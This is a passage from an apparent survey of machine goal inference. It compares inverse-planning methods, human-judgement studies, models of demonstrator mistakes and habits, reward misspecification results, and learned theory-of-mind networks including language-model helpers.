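An accuracy of 33 per cent with three gems, or 5 per cent with 20 aims, is no better than guessing. Value iteration did badly on these problems because it had not finished, so the results don't show that the Boltzmann formula was at fault. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the method advance information about which states the demonstrators would visit, its accuracy at the same point was 80 per cent in the maze, 96 with the blocks and 100 on the network. No real observer could have this information, but the results show that SIPS's main advantage is reaching a good answer with much less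 computation.

SIPS also tended to assign a high probability to one goal sooner. Halfway through the network attacks, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.24 for value iteration with advance information. If the demonstrator follows its plans faithfully, a few actions are enough to make one plan much more likely than the others.

The method that scores whole routes was more accurate than SIPS when the demonstrator behaved optimally. After three quarters of the actions, it ranked the true goal first every time in all four problems, while SIPS did so in 67 to 100 per cent of cases. However, the whole-route method took up to 30 times as long, because it has to plan a new route to every goal after every step.

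It also can't account for a demonstrator that makes its own goal unreachable. In the maze, each key can open only one door. In one recording, the demonstrator wants the blue gem but walks past two keys it needs and uses its only key on the first door in the way. After that, it can't reach any of the gems. SIPS inferred that the demonstrator wanted the blue gem, because one that plans only a few steps ahead could easily make this mistake. The whole-route method went back to treating the three gems as equally likely. Value iteration, even with advance information, picked the red gem.

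Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace part of that last error to the discounting of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal worth 1, and β = 5 as in their comparison, a demonstrator choosing between a step forward and a step back goes forward with probability 0.68 if the goal is three steps away, but 0.59 if it is ten steps away, because discounting shrinks the difference in value between the two options. Every step that leads towards both a near goal and a far one therefore counts as evidence for the nearer one.

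To infer the goal from the failed plan, SIPS needed 30 guesses per goal instead of ten, plus rejuvenation, which the researchers describe as hard to tune. They obtained the figures in the table without rejuvenation, so the two sets of results come from different versions of SIPS.

### Comparing the results with human judgement

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people draw the same conclusions as an inverse planner. In their first experiment, 16 people watched clips of a dot moving through a simple maze, 17 squares wide and nine high, with three marked goals. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien moving towards a goal. Each of the 99 clips paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

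People's ratings depended on what the dot could have done as well as what it did. A wall rose from the bottom edge of the maze, and goal B was in the lower right corner behind it. When the wall was solid, a dot going round the top might well have been heading for B. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went round the top, people rated B much less likely, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Inverse planning gives the same result without a special rule, because going round the top is a detour on the way to B only if there is a gap.

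In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same dot and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared four models with the average ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's predictions rose and fell exactly in line with people's judgements.

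| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The model with one fixed goal can explain a detour only as an error by the dot. Allowing the goal to change lets the observer give less weight to old evidence. In the first experiment, the model fitted best with a 25 per cent chance of a change after each move. If any new goal is drawn at random from the three, an observer who is 95 per cent sure of a goal starts the next move only 80 per cent sure of it. In the third experiment, the dot often passed through the same unmarked square from different starting points, and people inferred that it meant to stop there. A model that only allowed the goal to change could not predict that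 the dot would pass through that square again.

The "latest move only" model assumes that the dot wants whatever it has just moved towards. In the first experiment it scored 0.96, against 0.97 for the best model, because all four models made similar predictions for most clips. The clips that distinguished them were those in which the dot's recent moves suited A and B equally but its earlier route did not. After the dot had gone round a wall with a gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the latest-move model gave them almost equal probabilities. So people were using the whole path, although in many everyday cases the latest move would have been enough.

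No single model matched people's judgements best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains all the behaviour they have seen. In each experiment, the model that matched people best also gave the dots' paths the highest probability, which fits this explanation. But the researchers also chose the best β for each experiment, and it ranged from 0.5 to 5 for the best-matching models. The high correlations therefore show that inverse planning can reproduce people's judgements when it is adjusted to the task, but not how well it would predict them in a new task without that adjustment.

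The 2017 study used the food trucks to test more complex inferences. In the first experiment, 16 people saw 73 scenarios and rated how much the student wanted each kind of food and what he had believed about the far parking spot. In the second, people couldn't see the food carts and had to infer their locations from the path of someone looking for lunch. Participants knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts could each be open or closed. With six possible arrangements of the carts, this made 24 possible worlds.

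In one scenario, the person looks at the north spot, walks until he can see the west spot, and then goes back to the north one. People and the model agreed that the most likely arrangement was the Burmese cart in the north, the Afghan cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. The person would have had no reason to turn back unless the Afghan cart was closed.

Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two simplified versions and with a set of movement cues, such as whether the person was walking towards a particular truck.

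| Model | What he wanted | What he believed | Where the carts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| He always knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing either false beliefs or the effort of walking from the model made it worse at predicting both what people thought the student wanted and what they thought he believed. This is good evidence that people infer desires and beliefs together. The movement cues did about as well as the full model on beliefs, but their predictions fell mostly into two clusters, so they missed the finer differences between scenarios. They also needed ten adjustable weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The researchers left out five other scenarios in which the path made no sense for a rational agent, so the results don't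 show how people interpret such behaviour.

SIPS has had a smaller test of the same kind. Eight people judged ten routes through the maze of keys and gems, six of which included wasted effort or a failed plan. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and 0.51 with those of value iteration, even though value iteration had advance information.

Inferences that match people's judgements can still be wrong about the demonstrator's goal, because people make mistakes too. To test accuracy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had five people each produce 30 routes with known goals. After three quarters of each route, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of the maze problems and 73 per cent of the block problems. These results are well above chance and suggest that the model of a short-sighted planner is a reasonable approximation, at least for puzzles of this size.

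### Adding instructions to actions

When people talk as they work together, an observer can use what they say as further evidence about their goal. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) extended the maze so that a human and a robot worked together to get one of four gems for the human. At the start, the human could ask the robot for help, for example by saying "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" An outside observer then had to infer which gem the pair was after.

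The instruction changes only the starting weights. The observer multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of the instruction under that goal, then updates on the actions as before. To find that probability, the observer computes the best joint plan for the goal and keeps only the robot's important actions, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, then estimates how likely a person is to describe those actions in the instruction's words. If the plan requires no help from the robot, the model assigns only a 5 per cent probability to the human saying anything.

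In one maze, the human could reach the green gem without help. The red gem was closer to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems were closer to a blue one. A request to unlock the blue door therefore made yellow and blue more likely. If all four gems started out equally likely, and the request were 20 times as likely when the goal was yellow or blue as when it was red or green, the probabilities would become 0.48 each for yellow and blue and 0.02 each for red and green. The request could not distinguish yellow from blue, so that would depend on the pair's actions.

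Ying and colleagues tested this on 20 scenarios with 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. Before any action, the model gave the true goal an average probability of 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 without it, while people gave it 0.51 and 0.23. The model's averages were 0.65 and 0.55 halfway through, and 0.99 and 0.98 by the end. Instructions helped most at the beginning, when a helper has the most to gain from knowing the goal. In the maze with the blue door, people who saw only the actions did not catch up until step 30, when the robot unlocked the door that the human had mentioned at the start.

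The model's judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of people who saw the instructions and at 0.93 with those of people who did not. When people saw the instructions but the model did not use them, the correlation fell to 0.87. People also agreed with one another more when they saw the instructions.

To simplify the calculation, Ying and colleagues treat the human and the robot as a single agent with one goal and one plan. The observer then doesn't have to work out what each partner thinks the other knows, but this is an odd way to model an instruction, since partners who already share a plan have no need to discuss it. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves and chose which actions to mention. A real speaker might forget to ask for a key or describe a plan that isn't the best one, and the model can't allow for either. It could also be sensitive to small departures from efficient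 behaviour. Ying and colleagues noticed, but did not measure, that the inference could change if the human stood still for a few extra steps.

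## Demonstrators who make mistakes or follow habits

An observer that uses inverse planning has to assume how reliably the demonstrator plans. In the three-goal grid, the observer assumed β = 1, and a first step north raised the probability of A to 0.73. If the observer assumes β = 3 instead, the probability of A after the same step is 0.99. With β = 0.5, the probabilities are only 0.53 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.27 for C, because a less reliable demonstrator is more likely to step north while heading for B or C.

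Overestimating β makes the observer too confident. Suppose the demonstrator's true β is 0.5 and it wants C. It will start with a step north about 21 per cent of the time, and an observer that assumes β = 3 will then be 99 per cent sure of A. Underestimating β makes the observer slower to infer the goal. An observer that assumes β = 0.5 needs two steps north to be 76 per cent sure of A, roughly the confidence that an observer assuming β = 1 reaches after one. The observer can reduce both errors by treating β as another unknown and estimating it from how many steps the demonstrator wastes.

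### Random errors and habits

Adjusting β helps only if the errors are random. *GRAIL* gives an example of someone who leaves home for either a grocery store to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the store are equally quick, east then north or north then east, and this person consistently goes north first because that route passes through a park. One day they set off east. An observer that knows the habit should conclude that they are probably going to work, but one that knows only the distances can't tell, because east is an equally good start for both destinations.

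The Boltzmann formula gives equally good actions equal probability at every value of β, so it can't represent a preference between two equally quick routes. Suppose the destinations start out equally likely, and past walks show that the person heads east on 5 per cent of trips to the store and 50 per cent of trips to work. After seeing the person head east, an observer who knows this puts the probability of work at 0.50/0.55, or 0.91, while an observer who doesn't stays at 0.50.

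Habits that waste effort cause a different problem, because the Boltzmann formula treats each choice as independent. An observer using it counts ten repetitions of one habit as ten separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that each morning someone takes a route that passes a bakery and is two steps longer than the alternative. With β = 1, a person who doesn't care about the bakery would choose this route 12 per cent of the time, and one who likes the bakery just enough to make up for the extra steps would choose it 50 per cent of the time. After ten mornings, the evidence favours liking the bakery by more than a million to one, although the person may just have learned that route first.

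### Mistakes in the goal, the plan or the action

Some mistakes are neither random steps nor habits. A person who forgets their keys may walk to the bus stop by the shortest route. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extend the short-sighted planner behind SIPS so that the simulated demonstrator can go wrong at three points:

- it may temporarily replace its goal with a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word it is trying to spell;
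- it may make a bad plan by not looking far enough ahead, as in SIPS;
- it may carry out a different action from the one it planned, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

In one example, the demonstrator wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks but stacks them as "paer". Both people and the model identified the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the stack. An observer using the Boltzmann formula favoured "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

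Alanqary and colleagues compared their model's judgements with those of 18 people who watched 16 routes through the maze of keys and gems, and 27 people who each watched ten of 16 block sequences. The model's judgements correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher overall than those of any of the simpler models. It had a clear advantage when a demonstrator used up a key it needed in the maze or misspelled a word with the blocks.

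It did slightly worse than models with only action errors on stray steps in the maze, and slightly worse than other models on plan and action mistakes with the blocks. The Boltzmann model also matched people well on the planning mistakes with blocks, probably because the demonstrators corrected them within one or two actions, and such brief mistakes look much like random error. So an adjustable β may be enough when mistakes are brief, but longer ones need a model of what went wrong.

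These tests favoured the full model to some extent, because Alanqary and colleagues designed the sequences around the mistakes it represents and chose its settings to fit the same judgements. Most other settings also did well, so the result does not depend on one particular choice. People could infer the goal without identifying the mistake. They noticed 81 per cent of mistakes in the maze and 70 per cent with the blocks, but correctly identified action mistakes only 20 per cent of the time.

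### Learning habits from examples

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to make a model of the demonstrator more realistic. A designer can add detail by hand, as Alanqary and colleagues did, or the observer can learn the model from data, as GRAIL does. For each goal on its list, GRAIL trains a policy to imitate recordings of an agent pursuing that goal. The policy includes the agent's habits, so the observer does not need to know why the agent has them.

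The researchers tried three ways of training the policies. Behavioural cloning learns to predict the agent's action from the state it is in. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the policy against a second program that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the agent's. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) also trains the policy against such a program, but learns a reward function as well.

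When GRAIL sees part of a new path, it scores each goal g by how far that goal's policy is from the observed actions:

score(g) = −(1/T) Σ ‖π_g(s_t) − a_t‖²

Here T is the number of observed actions, a_t is the action at step t, and π_g(s_t) is what the policy for g would have done in the same state. GRAIL picks the goal with the highest score. If a robot arm moves 0.4 units along one axis, and the policies for two targets predict 0.5 and 0.1, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, so GRAIL picks the first target. Scoring the goals takes very little computation because GRAIL doesn't have to plan during observation. The score ranks the goals but is not a probability, so a helper can't use it directly to decide whether it is confident enough to act.

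The researchers built the park example in MiniGrid, using a simulated nine-by-nine grid. Their agent always started north when heading for one goal and east when heading for the other. All three versions of GRAIL identified every goal correctly after seeing between 20 and 40 per cent of a path. The baseline, GRAQL, did no better than chance. It uses Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error. The researchers attribute its result to the eastward start, which was equally good for both goals. But a northward start should have pointed to the northern goal even for an observer that didn't know the habit, so some of the gap may come from how well GRAQL had learned its action values.

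In a harder test, the agent made a pointless turn and turned back before every action. GRAIL learned from seven recordings for each goal. The table shows the F1 scores with six goals. The F1 score combines how often a method is right when it names a goal with how often it names that goal when it is the true one, and a perfect score is 1.

| Agent's behaviour | Path seen | Q-learning baseline | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
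|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointless turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Pointless turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Shortest path | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Shortest path | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Behavioural cloning beat the baseline by a wide margin when the agent wasted effort, but lost to it when the agent took the shortest path. An observer that assumes efficient behaviour needs no examples to predict an efficient agent, whereas behavioural cloning has to learn that behaviour from seven recordings. Scores varied considerably across the ten tasks behind each average, with a standard deviation of 0.17 for the average of 0.84 and 0.26 for the average of 0.57. When there were only two possible goals and the observer saw only 10 per cent of the path, the baseline scored 0.83 even with the pointless turns, slightly ahead of behavioural cloning at 0.80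 and well ahead of the other two methods.

The PandaReach experiment tested random errors instead. In it, a simulated robot arm reaches for one of up to four targets. GRAIL learned from 150 recordings per target and saw only 2 per cent of each new movement. The behavioural cloning version did best at every level of noise, the GAIL version improved relative to the others as the noise increased, and the AIRL version and the baseline, DRACO, lagged behind. For movements without added noise, *GRAIL* reports in its results that all three versions beat DRACO, but says in its introduction that they match or slightly trail methods of that type.

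GRAIL's main drawback is that it needs recordings for every goal, and someone has to know which goal the agent was pursuing in each. It also assumes that the true goal is on the list. In these tests, the agents had the same habits in the training recordings as in the new paths, so the results show that GRAIL can learn one agent's habits, but not that it could recognise the goals of an agent with different habits. The agents were also simulated, and the researchers invented their habits.

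### Whether behaviour can separate aims from mistakes

A person who walks through the park may enjoy it, or may never have considered another route. The difference matters to a helper planning their next trip. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that behaviour alone is not enough to answer such questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and habits. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, which is the best possible evidence. Even then, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, because for every reward there is a planner that produces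 the same behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always follows the observed policy.

Suppose a person leaves for work at 8.40 every day and arrives late. These are some of the possible explanations:

| What the person wants | How they plan | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| To arrive on time | Sensibly, but they underestimate the journey | Suggest leaving earlier |
| Nothing | They leave at 8.40 regardless | Nothing |
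| To leave at 8.40 | Perfectly | Make sure they leave at 8.40 |
| Not to leave at 8.40 | As badly as possible | Stop them leaving at 8.40 |
| To arrive late | They act as if they wanted the opposite, and underestimate the journey | Delay them |

When the observer knew how the demonstrator planned, as in the corridor with two doors, it could distinguish between rewards by watching the demonstrator in a new layout. That would not help here, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever the demonstrator does in any layout.

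Preferring the simplest explanation would not solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The second, third and fourth explanations in the table consist of little more than the policy, so they are among the shortest. The last explanation is the sensible one with the signs of both the planner and the reward reversed, so it is about as long as the original.

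The argument about length is sound, but explanations that are "about as long" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, as in the usual version of this prior, and reversing the signs adds ten bits, then wanting to be on time is 1,024 times as probable as wanting to be late. However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reversed explanation is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of one, so program length would be a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants to be late. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not help much, because the explanation that the person wants nothing takes about as long to run as the policy.

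Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the shortest ones. They point out that a sensible explanation has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, and that thinkers have long tried and failed to find a simple way to derive people's aims from their behaviour.

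This shows that the sensible explanation is complicated, but so is human behaviour. If aims and biases produce that behaviour, the shortest program for it might work by computing them first. The other explanations would have to include that program, which would make them slightly longer than the sensible one. But the sensible explanation also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and that may require information the behaviour doesn't contain. Nobody has shown whether a short program could recover that information. Even if one could, the reversed explanation would still be about as short.

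Real observers know more than the one in this argument. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Some of these could be modest. Assuming that people want something and do better than chance at getting it rules out three of the five explanations for the late commuter. To exclude "wants to leave at 8.40", the observer could assume that people mostly care about outcomes, not particular actions. That still leaves mixed explanations, in which a person plans sensibly in some situations and follows a fixed rule in others. A few assumptions can remove the most absurd explanations, but there is no proof that a short list is enough to identify the right one.

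Extra data can help if it includes more than behaviour. GRAIL avoids the problem because its training recordings are labelled with the agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will, or she may want Bob to win and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, an observer who knew what its parts represented could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would be much harder with a human brain.

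Observing more behaviour helps once the observer has a model of how the agent plans. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that demonstrations can yield a reward that works in new environments, even if they do not identify the reward completely. This holds when the demonstrations come from environments that differ enough in how actions change the state. The proof is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, in which the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation and lacks only an assumption about how it plans.

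### How far a wrong model distorts the reward

Any model of the planner that an observer has to assume will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much error this causes in the inferred reward. They measure its distance from the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order.

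A wrong β causes no error on this scale, because an observer that is free to infer any reward function can make up for it by changing the size of the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the conversion for a closely related model. If the demonstrator's true β is 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers rewards half their true size, so a step with a penalty of 1 appears to have a penalty of 0.5. The ranking of routes stays the same. In the grid, the observer had fixed the penalty for a step at 1 in advance, so a wrong β could greatly change its confidence instead.

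A wrong discount factor can be much more serious. In the corridor example, reading is worth 4 and is reached through the left door, while eating is worth 10 and is reached through the right. An alternative reward function gives 1,800 for using the right door and −1,990 for eating.

| Discount factor | Left, both rewards | Right, original reward | Right, alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
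| 0.91 | 3.6 | 9.1 | −10.9 |

An observer that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 cannot tell these rewards apart, because the values of both doors are the same. If the person's discount factor is 0.91, they would prefer the kitchen under the original reward and the study under the alternative. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error in the discount factor can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same is true of errors about what actions do, such as how often a stiff door opens on the first try.

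Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. If someone chooses the left door 501 times in 1,000, a Boltzmann observer infers a slight preference for left, and at 499 it infers a slight preference for right. Skalse and Abate's scale counts this as a complete reversal because it doesn't measure how strong the preferences are. A helper that gets the preference backwards does little harm if the person is nearly indifferent, but it could do a lot of harm if the person has strong preferences and chooses carelessly.

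These results show that an observer has no guarantee of accuracy in the worst case, not how often a typical observer would go wrong. Rewards like the 1,800 and −1,990 in the corridor are also implausible. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such rewards might avoid some of the problem, though the designer would then have to be sure that the true reward was not excluded too. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more encouraging result for demonstrators who are slightly wrong about the task. If a single reward close to the true one explains a demonstrator's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would.

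An observer may get no sign that its model of the agent's behaviour is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward, which may not be the agent's own. The demonstrator also may not have made a mistake. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider medical records that omit something the clinician knew. A doctor might withhold a standard drug because the patient mentioned an allergy that nobody wrote down, and an observer with only the record would see a poor decision. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible alternative to a mistake.

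Demonstrators can also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human error assume the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time. An observer that assumes this may treat a beginner's early attempts as evidence of what the beginner wants, even though the beginner does not yet know how to get it.

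## Training a model to infer goals, and testing it

An inverse planner has to work out how the demonstrator would pursue every candidate goal, and someone has to write its model of the demonstrator. The alternative is to train a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training uses recordings of many agents to adjust the weights until the network predicts the agents' goals or next actions well. The trained network can then make these predictions from observed behaviour without planning. GRAIL trains a separate policy for each goal, but a single network can handle many goals and many agents.

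### Learning about agents in general

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) introduced ToMnet, a network designed to learn how to learn about new agents, an approach called meta-learning. Its weights encode what the agents in the training recordings have in common. When ToMnet observes a particular agent, it condenses the observations into a list of numbers, called the agent embedding, which represents how that agent differs from the others. If the agents were students looking for lunch, the weights might encode that students take short routes, and the embedding might encode that a particular student likes Mexican food.

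Rabinowitz and colleagues also studied false beliefs. Psychologists test children's understanding of these with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who understand Sally's false belief expect her to look in the basket. The agents ToMnet was trained on could see only part of their surroundings, so they could be wrong about the rest. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that the network learned to allow for these mistakes without labels for the agents' beliefs, and that they could also train it to predict the beliefs themselves.

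A replication in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) casts doubt on how much such a network understands. A variant, ToMnet-N, predicted agents' paths accurately in a test modelled on the Sally story, but about 10 per cent of its training data consisted of false-belief scenarios. The replication attributes its success mainly to recognising patterns in that data. A network could pass by learning that an agent who didn't see an object move will go to the old place, but that pattern would give the wrong answer if someone had told Sally about the move.

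### Separate estimates of beliefs and desires

The individual numbers in ToMnet's embeddings have no assigned meaning, so nobody can change the beliefs it attributes to an agent and see how the prediction changes. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network that allows this.

Their simulated campus has 24 destinations, with four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise. Every destination is open, but an agent may believe that up to five of them are closed. For each trip, the agent picks a category according to its preferences, picks a destination in that category that it believes is open, and takes a nearly shortest route there. The network makes three estimates:

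- the agent's desires, from ten of its past trips;
- its beliefs, from a comparison of those trips with its five most recent ones, since an agent that has stopped going to its usual café may think the café is closed;
- its current goal, from the estimated desires, the estimated beliefs and the path so far.

The part that estimates the goal receives information about past trips only through the estimates of desires and beliefs, so Doering and colleagues call this design a bottleneck. They trained the network on 2,040 trips by 15 simulated agents, using the true desires, beliefs and goals as labels. The table shows how often it ranked the true destination first, alongside results for a network given only the current path. A random guess would be right about 4 per cent of the time.

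| Share of path seen | Path only, familiar agents | Structured, familiar agents | Path only, new agents | Structured, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1% | 13.9% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| 30% | 16.5% | 24.1% | 16.7% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 28.0% | 36.3% | 26.5% | 36.1% |
| 70% | 36.4% | 45.5% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| 90% | 51.5% | 58.5% | 50.6% | 60.4% |
| 100% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 45.7% | 56.9% |

The structured network did about as well with new agents as with familiar ones. The test was fairly mild because the new agents had different preferences but used the same campus and chose their routes in the same way.

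Doering and colleagues also tested a hand-built inverse planner that was given the agents' method for choosing routes. Halfway along the path, the planner was right 34.8 per cent of the time for familiar agents and 40.4 per cent for new ones. The network was slightly better on the familiar agents and worse on the new ones. By the end of the path, the planner was right 93.1 per cent of the time for familiar agents and the network only 55.6 per cent. The agent is then standing at its destination, but the network still often predicts a different one. The network averages over all the steps in the path, which dilutes the last one, and it receives no signal that the trip is over.

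The bottleneck may not explain the network's accuracy. A network with the same past trips and labels but no bottleneck scored 31.5 per cent at the halfway point, below the structured network's 36.3. But in a separate comparison with five training runs each, the version without the bottleneck was more accurate, averaging 25 per cent against 20.

The bottleneck's main advantage is that researchers can edit what passes through it. When Doering and colleagues replaced an agent's estimated desires with a desire for one other category, such as food, the probability of destinations in that category rose by 34 percentage points on average. Editing beliefs had much less effect. Marking the agent's true destination as closed lowered that destination's probability by only 1.5 points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, agents never head for a place they believe is closed, so the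 probability should have fallen to zero.

The network was also poor at identifying which places an agent believed were closed, with an F1 score of about 0.39. The score rose to 0.52 when the training data contained more false beliefs. Removing the belief estimate changed goal accuracy by less than one percentage point. A network can therefore predict destinations fairly well while learning little about what the agents believe.

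### Learning without labels

A simulator can supply the true goal and beliefs for every trip, but nobody can label real people's behaviour so reliably. *MindZero* trains a language model without such labels. The model reads a record of someone's behaviour and proposes several goals, each with a probability. A planner or a second language model then estimates how likely the observed actions would be under each goal, and how plausible the goal was to begin with. The training procedure rewards the model as follows:

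reward = Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal i. Suppose the model proposes "set the table" and "load the dishwasher", and that multiplying likelihood by prior gives 0.08 for the table and 0.02 for the dishwasher. The reward is −2.53 if the model is certain of the table, and also if it gives each goal a probability of 0.5. The highest possible reward for these two goals is −2.30, which the model gets by assigning them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, as Bayes' rule would. Over many examples, the model learns to produce such probabilities directly, and after training it no longer needs the planner or the second language model.

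The last term in the formula rewards the model for spreading probability over more than one goal. Without it, the model would always score best by putting all the probability on the most likely goal. The prior prevents the model from proposing a goal that includes every object in the apartment, which would seem to fit whatever the person picks up.

The researchers tested MindZero on Online Watch-And-Help, the test with a household helper. They also had 12 university students do four of the tasks themselves, with and without a helper. The table shows how much each helper sped up the work.

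| Model behind the helper | Simulated person | Human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small language model | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after MindZero training | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% |

In the household training, Qwen3-235B graded the small model by estimating likelihoods and priors, and the small model became a better helper than Qwen3-235B. The human experiment found no statistically significant difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash, but with 12 participants it could easily have missed a real one. Newer general-purpose models have since replaced the larger models compared here.

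The speed-up with the simulated person fell from 19.1 per cent to 17.0 per cent when the researchers removed the prior, to 10.3 per cent when the model could propose only one goal, and to 5.2 per cent when they removed the term that keeps possibilities open. A helper that commits to a goal too early can spend its time fetching the wrong things.

Some of the other results are less convincing. In a simpler grid task, where a person puts two of eight objects next to each other, MindZero gave speed-ups of 23.0 and 24.5 per cent while the larger models gave almost none. However, only MindZero's prompt included the fact that the person always picks up the nearer object first. In the household test, the researchers say they used different apartments for training and testing, but their appendix lists one of the two test apartments as a training apartment too.

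MindZero still depends on an assumption about how people plan, which is built into whatever estimates the likelihoods during training. If that assumption is wrong, there are no labels with which to detect the error.

### Working out what an unclear instruction means

Language models can also infer goals without special training, from a prompt that explains the task. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested this with the Instruction Inference task, which uses the maze of keys, doors and gems. A simulated person moves towards a gem and then asks for help. The agent must work out which gem the person wants, what help to give and what the person will do next. Of the 20 instructions, eight are clear, six leave out something important and six have more than one possible meaning.

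In one scenario, the person stands by a red door and says, "Give me a red key for this door?" Two red doors block the way to the gem, so a helpful agent would bring two red keys rather than the one literally requested.

Saad and colleagues tried two prompts with each of three language models. The basic prompt explained the game and included two example problems. The extended prompt had seven examples with step-by-step reasoning, and extra rules that told the model to infer the desired gem from the person's movement, the instruction and the grid. They also gave 52 people nearly the same information as the basic prompt and had each complete ten scenarios.

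| | Goal correct, basic prompt | Goal correct, extended prompt | Plan correct, basic prompt | Plan correct, extended prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | – | 71% | – |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed comparably to people with the extended prompt. When given the same information as people, both models did worse, although the gap for DeepSeek-R1 was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's five-point lead over people amounts to one scenario out of 20. These are older models, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do, but the large effect of the prompt is a reason to be cautious about any single score.

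### Telling inference from plausible guessing

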